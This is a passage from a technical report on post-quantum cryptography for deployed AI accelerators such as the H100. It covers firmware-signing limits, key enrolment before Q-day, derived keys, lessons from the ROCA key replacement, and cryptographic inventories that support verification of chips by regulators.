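The update offers almost no protection against an owner who wants to run forged firmware. The owner can remove the flash chip, bypass the controller and write any image, which the boot ROM will accept. A regulator could require an attestation report before Q-day to confirm that the owner has installed the update, but could not use that report to confirm that the update is still there a year later.

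The owner faces extra work on every board. If a technician needs half an hour per GPU, 10,000 GPUs take 5,000 hours, or about a month for a team of thirty. A government or large company could easily afford this. Frequent inspections might catch the work in progress, and seals might show that someone had opened the servers, but neither depends on the firmware update.

### Spare key slots

Some chips can hold several firmware-signing keys, so the manufacturer can revoke a stolen one. An ESP32 can hold hashes of up to three public keys. In the conservative revocation mode, the manufacturer revokes the old key after the bootloader and application have moved to the new one. In the aggressive mode, the chip revokes a key as soon as a signature check with that key fails.

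A slot can hold only a key for an algorithm that the ROM already supports. Most of the chips with the ECDSA flaw also support RSA, so Espressif says that devices in use can switch to RSA if they have an unrevoked slot. But Espressif also advises manufacturers in its manual to disable unused slots before shipping so that an attacker cannot add a key. Devices whose manufacturer filled only one slot and followed this advice have no slot left for the repair. The ESP32-C61 cannot be repaired because it supports only ECDSA.

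Switching algorithms does not protect against a quantum computer if none of the options is quantum-resistant. NVIDIA's DRIVE processors have fuses that select either RSA or the elliptic-curve scheme EdDSA, and Shor's algorithm breaks both.

A spare classical key gains a little time if the manufacturer has never published its public key. The fuses contain only a hash of the public key, and an attacker can't run Shor's algorithm without the key itself. But the first firmware signed with the spare key reveals the public key, and the attacker can then start computing the private key. Against a quantum computer built from cat qubits, a spare RSA-3072 key would gain about eleven days. Microchip's MEC172x supports up to 32 public keys, but at three and a half hours per P-384 key, an attacker could break all of them in less than five days.

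### Patches to the ROM

Manufacturers sometimes include a way to correct mistakes in the ROM. At power-on, the chip reads a few replacement instructions from fuses and runs them instead of the faulty ones. Whether this helps a chip already sold depends on who can still set those fuses.

In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. The flaw was in the chip's USB recovery mode and let anyone with the console run their own code. Only the factory could set the chip's patch fuses, so NVIDIA fixed new consoles but could not fix the millions already sold.

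A full ML-DSA or LMS check would probably not fit in such a patch. A short patch might instead make the ROM compare the firmware's hash with a value in fuses. Shor's algorithm could not defeat that comparison, but the chip could never run a different version of the first firmware it loads. NVIDIA has not said whether the H100 has patch fuses, or whether anyone can set them after the chip leaves the factory.

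### Chips with a quantum-safe check from the start

Other manufacturers had already put post-quantum checks into products around the time the H100 went on sale. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* (2022) announced the SLB 9672, a TPM that protects its firmware updates with XMSS. The TPM's other functions still use classical cryptography, and the *OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672 FW15* product page lists RSA-4096 and P-384 as its strongest public-key algorithms.

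This arrangement leaves the TPM's attestation open to forgery after Q-day, but Infineon could still repair it by adding a new algorithm through the protected update process. New firmware normally has to go through that process because a TPM stores its firmware inside the chip, so an owner cannot replace it by rewriting an external flash chip, as on a GPU board.

The hardware still limits what a firmware update can add. In *Firmware integrity in the quantum age*, an Infineon slide deck, Schläffer proposes to "ship today and update cryptography later" but notes that the hardware must support the new algorithms. EnactTrust (2026), which sells TPM update software, expects full post-quantum functions in a successor, the SLB 9678.

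Intel's move to quantum resistance started with microcode, the low-level instructions that control how its processors carry out more complex operations. Computers load microcode patches at start-up, and the processor checks that each one is genuine. Intel's *Securing the Future* says the company began introducing quantum-resistant microcode authentication in 2023, and lists Core Ultra processors and Xeon 6 server processors with performance cores as having it. An attacker with a quantum computer should therefore be unable to forge microcode for these processors. But the attestation keys for Intel's TDX still use P-256.

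Older processors do not get this protection. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server uses Xeon 8480C processors, whose generation is not on Intel's list. Intel promises full post-quantum compliance by 2030, and only for new platforms.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, went furthest by putting the check in the boot ROM. Its first chips, from 2024, can verify SPHINCS+ (standardised by NIST as SLH-DSA) signatures with code that fits in a 32-kilobyte ROM alongside the ROM's other functions. The SPHINCS+ public key is only 32 bytes, so it fits directly in one-time-programmable memory, but each signature takes up about 8 kilobytes of flash that could otherwise hold code.

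The designers accepted the large signature because they could never change the algorithm. They estimated that an ML-DSA-65 signature and public key would take about 5 kilobytes together, but they considered a new attack on lattices more likely than one on hash functions. Anthropic's lattice attack two years later supports their caution, although it did not break ML-DSA. LMS signatures would have been about a quarter of the size and twice as fast to check, but the designers rejected LMS because restoring a signing key incorrectly from a backup could make the signer use a one-time key twice.

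NIST changed SPHINCS+ slightly while turning it into a standard. Because OpenTitan adopted the scheme early, the ROM in its first chips contains the version from before the change, and only later chips follow the final standard. The manufacturer can sign firmware separately for the older chips, but it has to maintain the older scheme for as long as it supports them.

### Lessons for chips already sold

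OpenTitan's and Intel's approaches depend on features built into the silicon, so they can guide only the next generation of accelerators. NVIDIA could partly copy Infineon's approach by shipping firmware for the H100 and its external controller that requires a hash-based signature on every later update. NVIDIA would not need to wait for a post-quantum identity key or new certificates, and every update before Q-day could go through the existing classical check.

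A manufacturer can rely on repairing infected chips only if it prepared for this in the ROM. *Device Boot-up Security Restoration with Post-Quantum Split-key KEM* (Ahola, Sovio and Ekberg, 2025) proposes a repair method for Huawei's devices. The user puts the device into the ROM's emergency download mode, so that no infected software runs. The user and the device each hold part of a secret, so an attacker who has read the device's part still lacks the user's. Together, the user and the device set up an encrypted connection to the manufacturer, which sends clean firmware.

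The ROM must contain this protocol, so a chip sold without it cannot gain it later. The protocol is also designed for a user who wants the device repaired, so an owner who installed the forged firmware on purpose would have no reason to start the process.

### Repairs on an H100-class GPU

NVIDIA still maintains firmware for H100 systems. Its *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* describes a July 2026 release that updates the host computer's secure boot keys but changes nothing in the GPU tray. NVIDIA can therefore replace trusted keys on machines already in use when those keys are in rewritable memory.

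On the GPU, the most useful change would be to the FSP's firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP handles configuration requests through a "Management Partition", using the same message system as the request to start the GSP. This suggests that replaceable firmware reads both kinds of message and could be updated to expect a longer, post-quantum signature on the GSP loader. Unlike the ESP32's bootloader, the FSP receives the next program from the driver each time the GPU powers on, so this check would matter every time.

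The table shows what NVIDIA could change, assuming that the processors have enough memory and that the boot ROM accepts only classical signatures.

| Can an update fix it? | Part | What the update could do | What remains after Q-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Recording of encrypted traffic between driver and GPU | Add a post-quantum key exchange to the driver and GSP firmware | Traffic recorded before the update |
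| Yes | Reference values for measurements | Sign new manifests with a post-quantum key and update the verifiers | Verifiers that still accept the old signatures |
| Partly | GSP loader and resource manager | Make the FSP and the loader demand post-quantum signatures | Forged FSP firmware can remove the checks |
| Partly | Installation of new FSP firmware | Demand a post-quantum signature on every update | Direct writes to flash, and any open recovery mode |
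| Partly | External controller | Add a hash-based check on the flash | Forged controller firmware, or an owner who bypasses the controller |
| Partly | Return of old firmware | Raise the version fuses and replace both copies | Forged firmware with a higher version number |
| Partly | Signature on attestation reports | Add ML-DSA to the code that signs reports | The chip still needs a new certified key |
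| No | Boot ROM's check on FSP firmware | Nothing, unless the ROM has a suitable patch mechanism | Anyone who forges the signature and can write to flash controls the GPU |
| No | Firmware-signing key accepted by the ROM | At most, switch to a spare classical key | The attacker can break the spare key too |
| No | Fused P-384 identity key | Nothing, because the fuses are permanent | Anyone who recovers the key can impersonate the chip |

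## Giving deployed chips post-quantum keys before Q-day

A firmware update cannot change the P-384 identity key fused into an H100, but it could give the chip a second, post-quantum key. The harder part is enrolment, which means registering the new key so that verifiers accept it as that chip's key. The chip has to sign the new key with its old identity key, and verifiers can trust that signature only while nobody else can sign with the old key.

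### The enrolment protocol

NVIDIA has not announced an enrolment procedure for its GPUs, but its existing attestation process supplies most of the parts. A procedure could work like this:

1. NVIDIA releases firmware that can create ML-DSA keys, and the operator installs it. The boot ROM checks its classical signature, which nobody can forge yet.
2. NVIDIA's enrolment server sends the chip a random number. The firmware creates an ML-DSA key pair and signs the number with the private key to prove that it holds it.
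3. The firmware puts the random number and a hash of the new public key into an attestation report. The attestation key signs the report, and the identity key certifies the attestation key.
4. NVIDIA checks the signatures, the random number and the firmware measurements, and looks up the identity key in its factory records. If everything matches, it issues a certificate for the new key under a post-quantum root.
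5. NVIDIA adds the whole exchange to a log and publishes a hash of the log every day, so that anyone can later confirm when the enrolment took place.

The measurements show that the chip is running a release that keeps the new key secret, rather than an older one with a bug that exposes it. The factory records guard against an attacker who has secretly broken an issuing key and tries to enrol chips that were never made.

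NVIDIA already uses one kind of key to help certify another in its switch trays. Each TPM has an endorsement key, certified by the TPM's manufacturer, that proves ownership of the TPM. NVIDIA's provisioning facility then certifies a separate key for signing attestation reports, according to the company's *TPM Certificates* (2026).

The new root will sign few certificates, so it can use LMS or SLH-DSA and avoid relying on lattices. The chip could also enrol a spare SLH-DSA key in the same session, so that it would still have a trusted key to authenticate a replacement if someone suddenly broke ML-DSA. At the highest security level, an SLH-DSA public key is only 64 bytes and a signature is at least 29,792 bytes, but the chip would not need to make any of these signatures unless ML-DSA were broken.

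Customers who trust NVIDIA's new certificates can ignore the log, but a regulator that does not fully trust NVIDIA needs it to prove that the old signatures in each record date from before Q-day. The log can use the same paired hashing as the daily batches of attestation reports. If NVIDIA enrolled ten million chips in one batch, proving that the batch included a given record would take 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

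The enrollment dates also help if Q-day came earlier than the public knew. Suppose it emerges in 2036 that a government had a working machine in 2032. Verifiers can then reject the chips enrolled after that machine started and keep trusting the rest.

### Why the same steps fail after Q-day

Suppose an attacker recovers a chip's identity key in 2034 while NVIDIA is still accepting enrolments. The attacker creates an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop and uses the stolen key to sign a forged attestation report for it. The report passes NVIDIA's checks because it includes the random number the server has just sent, and the identity key belongs to a real chip in the factory records. NVIDIA then issues a genuine post-quantum certificate for the key on the laptop, and verifiers may accept it for years.

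If the real chip also tries to enrol, NVIDIA sees two requests for one identity but cannot tell which is false. An owner who wants to deceive a regulator would keep the real chip from contacting the server. Verifiers therefore need a cut-off date, after which they reject the old key and any new key backed only by the old key.

The deadline for giving a chip post-quantum keys depends on the elliptic curve its current keys use. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, Intel processors with P-256 attestation keys need new keys sooner than the GPUs beside them.

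### Where the new private key can live

An attacker with a quantum computer cannot compute an ML-DSA private key from its public key. But the attacker may be able to forge firmware, and forged firmware might read the private key from inside the chip.

The simplest place to keep the ML-DSA key is the flash memory on the board, but anyone with a flash programmer can read it there unless it is encrypted. The encryption key can be derived from the device secret. wolfSSL's TPM software for the Jetson Orin, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and other embedded devices, protects its stored data this way, as Ishikiriyama explains in *Bringing Post-Quantum TPM 2.0 to the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfTPM* (2026). However, if the encryption key depends only on the device secret, forged firmware with the same privileges as the genuine firmware can also obtain it, decrypt the ML-DSA key and send that key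 to another computer.

Adding the firmware's version number to the key derivation, as AMD does for its processors' report-signing keys, keeps an old release from obtaining a newer release's key. It does not stop an attacker who can forge the firmware signature, because that attacker can also choose the version number.

A firmware's hash is much harder to imitate than its signature. With layered key derivation, the boot ROM gives the first mutable firmware a value, *s*₁ = *F*(*S*, *m*₁), that depends on both the device secret *S* and the firmware's hash *m*₁. The firmware uses *s*₁ as the seed for its ML-DSA key. If an attacker changes even one instruction and forges the signature, the firmware still runs, but its hash produces a different seed, so it cannot derive the enrolled key. Even with Grover's algorithm, an attacker would need about 2¹⁹² steps to write malicious firmware with the same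 SHA-384 hash as a genuine release.

| Where the ML-DSA private key comes from | Attacker who can read the flash | Attacker who can install forged firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted flash | Gets the key | Gets the key |
| Flash, encrypted under the device secret | Does not get the key | Gets the key |
| Device secret and firmware version number | Does not get the key | Gets the key by claiming the right version |
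| Device secret and the ROM's hash of the firmware | Does not get the key | Does not get the key |

### Conditions for the derived key

The last row of the table holds only if the chip's design meets four conditions:

- The device secret is a random value with no public key, unlike the fused P-384 private key.
- The ROM or other fixed hardware hashes the first mutable firmware, rather than relying on the firmware to report its own hash.
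- The ROM blocks access to the device secret before that firmware starts, and no debugging or recovery mode restores it. Forged firmware that could read *S* would combine it with the genuine hash and get the genuine seed.
- The genuine firmware never reveals the seed. A bug that leaks it exposes the chip's key for as long as verifiers accept that release.

No public document shows that Hopper or Blackwell meets all four. For the H100, the open questions are still whether it has a fused secret separate from the identity key, and whether anything below the FSP's firmware measures that firmware. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card comes closer to meeting them. *BlueField-3 Certificates* says that the hardware root of trust and "secure privileged code" create the certificates that carry the card's firmware hashes. But BlueField-3 is a different chip, and the page does not explain when the card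 locks its secret.

Outsiders could test part of this on an H100 by updating only the FSP's firmware. If the attestation key changes, that firmware's measurement is used to derive the key. The test would not show whether the ROM or the firmware itself took the measurement, so NVIDIA would still have to publish that part of the design.

Enrolment is worth doing even if the H100 fails these conditions. An attacker who breaks the P-384 key of a chip that isn't enrolled can impersonate it from anywhere, whereas enrolment forces the attacker to also break the firmware-signing key, probably RSA-3072, and get forged firmware onto that particular board. Enrolment therefore helps a customer worried about outsiders much more than a regulator worried about the chip's owner.

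Even a perfectly derived key proves only what the chip loaded at its last reset. An owner could start the genuine firmware, answer the regulator's challenge, and then restart with a forged version. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times, with short deadlines, make this harder because each restart interrupts the chip's work.

### Firmware updates after enrolment

The derived key depends on the hash of the first mutable firmware, so every update to that firmware changes the key. Before Q-day, the chip can enrol again, using its old identity key to vouch for the new key. Four such updates a year on 10,000 GPUs would require 40,000 new certificates, which NVIDIA could issue automatically.

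Re-enrolment becomes much harder after Q-day because the identity key can no longer be used to authenticate anything. The old firmware holds the enrolled key, but it cannot compute the new firmware's key because the ROM has blocked access to the device secret. The new firmware has its own key but cannot sign with the enrolled one. If the old firmware leaves a password in flash to identify its successor, forged firmware can read the password too. Unless the ROM can pass a secret to an approved successor, a chip in its owner's hands cannot prove to a remote verifier that the new key is its own.

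NVIDIA could avoid most of this by splitting the firmware. A small first program would contain only the post-quantum signature check and the key derivation, and NVIDIA would stop changing it before Q-day. The chip would be enrolled under this program's key. At each start-up, the program would certify a new attestation key for the firmware that loads next, so NVIDIA could keep updating everything else without enrolling the chip again. The small program would have to be nearly free of bugs, because the chip would lose its enrolled identity if NVIDIA replaced the program after Q-day.

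### Software and standards available in 2026

Researchers and companies have already built several of the parts. Keylime is an open-source system for attesting large numbers of machines. An agent program on each machine gets a signed report from the TPM and sends it to a verifier. *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation* (Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy) adds ML-DSA-87 to the agent and to the software between it and the TPM. The paper uses a firmware TPM, a program that does a TPM's job in a protected area of the main processor.

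They tested it on an emulated Arm board. Producing a report took 0.72 seconds with ML-DSA-87, the same as with RSA-2048, while P-256 took 0.28 seconds. Their conclusion that the new algorithm adds no delay is therefore true only in comparison with RSA. Creating an attestation key took about 12 seconds with ML-DSA-87, slightly less than with either older algorithm. The signature grew from 64 bytes with P-256 to 4,627 bytes with ML-DSA-87, which matters little for a machine that reports over a data-centre network.

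Vaccaro and colleagues used a firmware TPM because they could not buy a hardware one with post-quantum algorithms. By November 2026, wolfSSL's software supported two such hardware TPMs, the QVault and Infineon's SLB 9678. *wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes the QVault as among the first to build these algorithms into silicon. The SLB 9678 succeeds the SLB 9672, whose update check is hash-based. According to *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), the SLB 9678 can also communicate over SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs use for attestation. An operator could put such a TPM in a server that accepts a replacement, but it would attest to the server's start-up, not the GPU's.

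The closest test on NVIDIA hardware that customers already own is on the Jetson Orin, which has no separate TPM chip. NVIDIA supplies a firmware TPM without post-quantum algorithms, and wolfSSL's version now runs beside it on the same processor. Ishikiriyama measured 914 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second on wolfSSL's version and 22 P-256 signatures a second on NVIDIA's. wolfSSL's version reserves about half a megabyte of the roughly 47 megabytes of working memory available.

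It is still an early preview. Linux loads the program from its own file system, so the program can sign for applications but cannot attest to how the machine started. wolfSSL plans to build it into the protected operating system, which loads earlier. A firmware TPM also shares a chip with the software it attests to, and Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfTPM on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin firmware TPM*, does not consider it equivalent to a separate chip when an attacker has physical access to the device. The program runs on the Jetson's fast processor cores, so it is also weak evidence that ML-DSA would fit on the small security processors inside an H100.

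The attestation protocol, SPDM, is ready too. In May 2025 the industry body DMTF published version 1.4, which adds ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures and ML-KEM key exchange. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), a device can now keep a separate bank of up to eight certificate chains for each signature algorithm. A GPU could hold its old P-384 chain in one bank and a new ML-DSA-87 chain in another. SPDM has had commands for installing new certificates since version 1.2, and version 1.4 extends the certificate request and installation messages to the post-quantum algorithms. These messages could carry much of the enrolment exchange.

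SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode, so the two sides cannot agree to use a classical and a post-quantum signature together. A verifier that needed both signatures on every report would have to run the exchange twice or use a method outside the standard. NVIDIA would also have to change the GPU firmware and the matching driver, which currently accepts only P-384.

### What happened when ROCA forced a mass key replacement

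In 2017 the industry had to replace keys in a very large number of chips at short notice. Researchers had found that Infineon's chips generated RSA keys from primes with a recognisable structure. The flaw, which they called ROCA, let an attacker compute the private key from the public key. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, breaking one 2,048-bit key took about 140 years of processor time and $1,000 of electricity. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), puts the number of affected chips at a billion or more.

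Estonia had about 800,000 affected identity cards, which people used to log in to services and sign documents. The researchers warned RIA on 30 August 2017, and the repair went out on 25 October, eight weeks later. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. About 330,000 cards had new keys by 8 December, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 of the suspended ID cards. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) describes this as 95% of the cards that people used electronically, but it was only 65% of all the suspended cards. Most of the rest had not been used electronically for a year. The government revoked nearly 300,000 certificates on 1 April.

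Estonia could move this fast because the cards already contained elliptic-curve code, which ROCA did not affect. The repair switched them from RSA to P-384, and each card generated its new key internally. Estonia also had a system for updating cards over the internet, although it had trouble handling the number of users at first. Cybernetica estimates that replacing the cards physically would have taken at least a year. Documents signed with the old keys remained valid because Estonian digital signatures carry a timestamp, which cardholders could use to show that they had signed before the flaw became known.

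An H100 would need new ML-DSA code before it could generate a new key, so NVIDIA should expect more than eight weeks of preparation. Installation could go faster than in Estonia, because one operator may control thousands of GPUs and can update them with a few commands.

Replacing keys in TPMs was messier. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) told users to update Windows, get new TPM firmware from their computer's manufacturer, clear the TPM, and register again with each service that relied on its keys. Some manufacturers might never release the firmware. Installing it left the old, weak keys in place, so Microsoft provided a script that warned users who had updated a TPM without clearing it. An accelerator could similarly end up with firmware that supports ML-DSA but no certificate for its new key.

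ROCA was easier to repair than a broken P-384 key would be, because many TPMs kept a sound identity. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka et al., 2024) examined data from 78 TPM firmware versions and found that the vulnerable Infineon TPMs generated weak keys but had sound endorsement keys, which the manufacturer had apparently created outside the chip. The sample contained only two such endorsement keys, though the paper notes that generating keys outside the chip also speeds up production. The old identity could therefore vouch for new keys even after the flaw became public. After Q-day, an attacker will be able to forge an H100's old identity, so it can't be trusted to vouch for new keys.

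Svenda and colleagues also found a flaw in some of Intel's firmware TPMs that lets anyone with nine old signatures recover the private key. Intel had already fixed the signing code in later firmware, but an update cannot protect a key that has already leaked through published signatures. The owner has to create a new key and stop verifiers from accepting the old one.

Keys whose hashes are in fuses do not get replaced. Attackers have leaked several manufacturers' private signing keys for Boot Guard, Intel's secure boot feature, and the firmware security company Binarly (2025) was still finding devices that relied on them. Accelerators can get new identity keys because these can sit alongside the fused one, but the firmware-signing key does not get replaced because its hash is in fuses, as with Boot Guard.

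### Chips that miss enrolment

Some chips will miss the cut-off even if NVIDIA offers enrolment early. Among the chips at risk, those in a cluster without an internet connection are the easiest to enrol. The operator can collect their requests on a disk, carry it to a connected computer, and bring back the certificates, if NVIDIA allows a longer deadline for the random numbers. Chips in storage or under repair are harder to enrol because someone has to remember them and power them on.

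Resold chips are more likely to be missed, because a second owner may have no support contract and may never hear about enrolment. If the first owner enrolled the chip, the new owner can keep using its certificate, but only a derived key guarantees that the first owner has not kept a copy.

Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to avoid enrolling, because NVIDIA would learn from the request that the chip is running and might learn where it is. NVIDIA or a regulator could promise not to punish owners who enrol, but few would believe it. An operator or government that opposes verification can also openly refuse to enrol, and only a legal or contractual rule could compel it.

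A regulator cannot assume that chips without new keys have stopped working. Suppose NVIDIA's records show that an operator bought 10,000 GPUs and 9,300 have enrolled. The regulator knows to ask about the other 700, but they may have failed, moved to another country or gone into a hidden cluster. Estonia's figures suggest that many chips could go unenrolled even without bad intentions, since about a third of the suspended cards never got new keys.

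A chip that was not enrolled before Q-day could still be enrolled afterwards at a laboratory that the regulator trusts. The owner sends in the chip, and technicians inspect the board, rewrite the flash with genuine firmware and read the new public key over a direct cable. Physical custody, rather than a signature from the old key, then shows that the new key belongs to the chip. The technicians need to be sure that nobody has altered the chip, and the derived-key conditions must hold, or the owner can extract the key once the chip is returned. This is practical for hundreds of chips but very expensive for hundreds of thousands.

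### Symmetric keys shared with the vendor

A chip can also prove its identity without a digital signature if it shares a secret symmetric key with the vendor. The vendor sends a random number, and the chip hashes it together with the key and its measurements and returns the result. The vendor does the same calculation and checks that the results match. Like a device secret, the shared key has no public half for a quantum computer to attack. SPDM has supported sessions based on shared symmetric keys since version 1.1.

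If the vendor recorded a chip's secret at the factory, that shared key could authenticate an ML-DSA key for the chip even after Q-day, so the chip would have no enrolment deadline. Intel keeps a copy of one secret from each processor with SGX, the older confidential-computing feature that TDX attestation builds on, so that it can recognise the processor and certify new keys. The Estonian cards also contain symmetric card-management keys, which ROCA did not affect.

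A vendor that held the device secret *S* could also solve the update problem. It could compute *F*(*S*, *m*₁) for any new firmware, work out the ML-DSA public key that the chip will derive, and certify that key before releasing the firmware.

This may be possible for an H100, depending on which secrets NVIDIA kept. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the fused private key but has not said whether it keeps a copy of any other secret. If it kept none, it could still set up shared keys before Q-day. The chip would derive a key from *s*₁ and send it to NVIDIA under post-quantum encryption, signing the message with its old identity key. The chip would then need only hashing for later reports, so this method suits a processor too small to sign with ML-DSA. But anyone who recorded the message and later broke the encryption would learn the shared key, a risk that enrolling a public key avoids.

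The vendor's database of keys would become an attractive target. The keys of ten million chips fit in 320 megabytes, and a thief who copied them could impersonate every one of those chips. A stolen list of ML-DSA public keys would not make this possible. Specialised security hardware can protect the database, but the vendor has to keep it safe and available for as long as anyone uses the chips.

Anyone who can check a response authenticated with a symmetric key can also forge one. This may not bother a customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but it probably would bother a treaty partner, because NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, could invent reports from chips that are switched off or hide what other chips are doing. NVIDIA could derive a separate key for each verifier so that one verifier could not forge responses to another, but NVIDIA could still forge all of them.

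## Listing the cryptography in an accelerator fleet

An operator can plan updates and enrolments only for the keys it knows about. A cryptographic inventory is an organisation's record of all the cryptography it uses. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) is a machine-readable list of the algorithms, keys, certificates and protocols in one product or system. An operator can build most of its inventory by combining the CBOMs of everything it owns.

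The NSA (2026) describes a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a "list of ingredients" for an application. An SBOM might show that a server's management software includes version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. That library supports RSA, elliptic-curve and post-quantum signatures, so the entry does not show which of them the software uses or with which keys, whereas a CBOM does.

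### The CycloneDX format

CycloneDX is an open format for bills of materials from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It has covered cryptography since version 1.6, released in 2024. CycloneDX's *cryptographic key* page lists four types of entry: algorithms, certificates, protocols and "related" material, which includes keys. Entries refer to one another. For example, a certificate's entry points to the key it certifies and the algorithm used to sign it.

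The format also distinguishes between containing an algorithm and using it. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM*, a library "provides" the algorithms it contains, whether or not any application uses them.

An entry for an H100's identity key, and for the algorithm it uses, might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Entry for the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| type | Kind of key or secret | Private key |
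| state | Stage of the key's life, such as active, suspended or compromised | Active |
| size | Length in bits | 384 |
| securedBy | What protects the key | Fuses |
| creationDate | When the key was made | Known to NVIDIA |
| curve | Elliptic curve | P-384 |
| executionEnvironment | Where the algorithm runs | Probably firmware inside the GPU |
| classicalSecurityLevel | Strength against ordinary computers, in bits | 192 |
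| nistQuantumSecurityLevel | Strength against quantum computers, in NIST's categories | 0 |

Such entries are useful when an algorithm suddenly looks weak. After the NSA's advisory of December 2026, an operator with a complete CBOM could search for P-256 and find the attestation keys of its Intel processors. It would have to search by curve rather than by quantum security level, which is 0 for P-256, P-384 and RSA-3072 even though an attacker may break them at different times.

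The guide has no field for recording whether anyone can replace a key. Readers may be able to infer this from the "securedBy" entry, but only if they know that fuses are permanent. Operators can add their own fields, though other organisations' software may not be able to process them.

### What US guidance asks agencies to list

US federal agencies have had to keep cryptographic inventories since 2022, but the rules differ on what the inventories must cover. The U.S. Code section *Inventory of cryptographic systems; migration to post-quantum cryptography* covers technology "vulnerable to decryption by quantum computers". Read literally, this excludes a boot ROM, which checks signatures but doesn't decrypt anything. White House guidance from November 2022 explicitly includes hardware that creates or validates digital signatures.

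The current guidance is *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a June 2026 memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget. It tells agencies to start with their most important systems and most sensitive data, keep a continuously updated inventory, using automated tools where possible, and feed the results into a central CBOM. The memorandum lists the vulnerable algorithms, including RSA and ECDSA, and requires agencies to identify systems that cannot support post-quantum cryptography and prioritize replacing them. It also requires device attestation, which is "often rooted in" a TPM, to move to post-quantum algorithms. National security systems are exempt.

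Vought does not specify which fields a CBOM should contain. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the executive order behind the memorandum, assigns this to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with NIST. By 19 March 2027, CISA must publish minimum elements that allow automated assessment of both hardware and software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) already does the equivalent for software inventories, and was published in July with the backing of agencies in more than a dozen countries. If CISA adds a CBOM field for whether a key or algorithm is permanent, accelerator buyers will have a standard way to request that information.

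### An eight-GPU server

An example server has eight H100 GPUs, two main processors, a TPM, a baseboard management controller (BMC), eight ConnectX-7 network cards and a BlueField-3 data-processing unit (DPU). NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs to one another.

The table covers the keys that sign attestation reports. Some entries come from NVIDIA's description of the switch tray in its newer GB200 systems, because that description lists the algorithms for each part. "Unknown" means the table's sources do not give the answer, though the vendor may have published it elsewhere.

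| Part | Signing algorithm | Where the private key is | Can it change? | Who knows the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | P-384 | Fuses | No | NVIDIA |
| External security controller | P-384 in the GB200 tray, probably the same here | Inside the controller | Unknown | NVIDIA and Microchip |
| Intel processor with TDX | P-256 | Derived from fused secrets | Key yes, algorithm unknown | Intel |
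| AMD processor with SEV-SNP | P-384 | Derived from a fused secret and firmware versions | Key yes, algorithm unknown | AMD |
| TPM | P-384 in the GB200 tray, only RSA-2048 or P-256 on many older models | Inside the TPM | Key yes, algorithm on some models | The TPM's manufacturer |
| BMC | An external controller signs for it in the GB200 tray, unknown here | Unknown | Unknown | The server's manufacturer |
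| ConnectX-7 network card | Unknown | Unknown for the factory key | Boot-time keys yes, factory key unknown | NVIDIA |
| BlueField-3 DPU | Unknown | Unknown for the factory key | Boot-time keys yes, factory key unknown | NVIDIA |
| NVSwitch | An external controller signs with P-384 in the GB200 tray, unknown here | Unknown | Unknown | NVIDIA |

According to NVIDIA, the ConnectX-7 has a layered certificate chain and spare customer slots like the BlueField-3's, but it creates one more certificate each time it starts.

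One part can have more than one identity. The BlueField-3 has two roots of trust, according to NVIDIA's manual for the card's management software. The internal one reports on the card's processors and network functions, and the external one reports on the card's own BMC. The example server therefore has at least 21 identities: eight for the GPUs, two for the main processors, one for the TPM, eight for the network cards and two for the DPU. External controllers on the server's other boards add more. An operator with 10,000 GPUs would have 1,250 of these servers and at least 26,250 identities to track.

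Software can collect some of this automatically. In the GB200 tray, the BMC answers requests over Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. It lists five external controllers that can attest: one each for the BMC, the processor and a programmable logic chip, and two for the NVSwitches. The software can then download each controller's certificate chain and a signed report that names its algorithm. The TPM is not on the list, so the software has to query it separately through the switch's operating system.

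A complete inventory would need a second table listing the signatures that each part's boot ROM checks. Almost every cell would be blank. The GPU's entry would be "probably RSA-3072", and the external controller's would be a guess.

### What scanners cannot find

Vought names three kinds of tool for building the inventory. One analyses SBOMs, another searches code for cryptographic functions, and the third monitors network traffic for protocols. All three work well for ordinary software, but none can examine a boot ROM.

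The ROM's code is part of the silicon, so it isn't in any software package, and vendors rarely publish its source. Its signature check runs inside the chip before the operating system starts and produces no network traffic. Keys in fuses are even harder to inventory, because a chip that protects its identity key properly will not let any program read it.

A specialist can infer from a firmware file which signature algorithm the vendor uses now. A 384-byte signature, for example, suggests RSA-3072. But the file does not show whether the ROM would accept another algorithm, whether the chip has a spare key slot, or whether its fuses hold a device secret.

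An inventory built only with these tools can therefore show a migration as complete when it isn't. If an operator moves a server's operating system, network connections and BMC to post-quantum algorithms, the scanners find no RSA or elliptic-curve keys and mark the server as finished. Each GPU, however, still accepts firmware with an RSA signature and identifies itself with P-384. The operator depends on the vendor to disclose the cryptography that is permanent in the chip. OpenTitan is an exception because its ROM code is open source, so anyone can read which signatures it accepts.

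### Vendors' plans for post-quantum roots of trust

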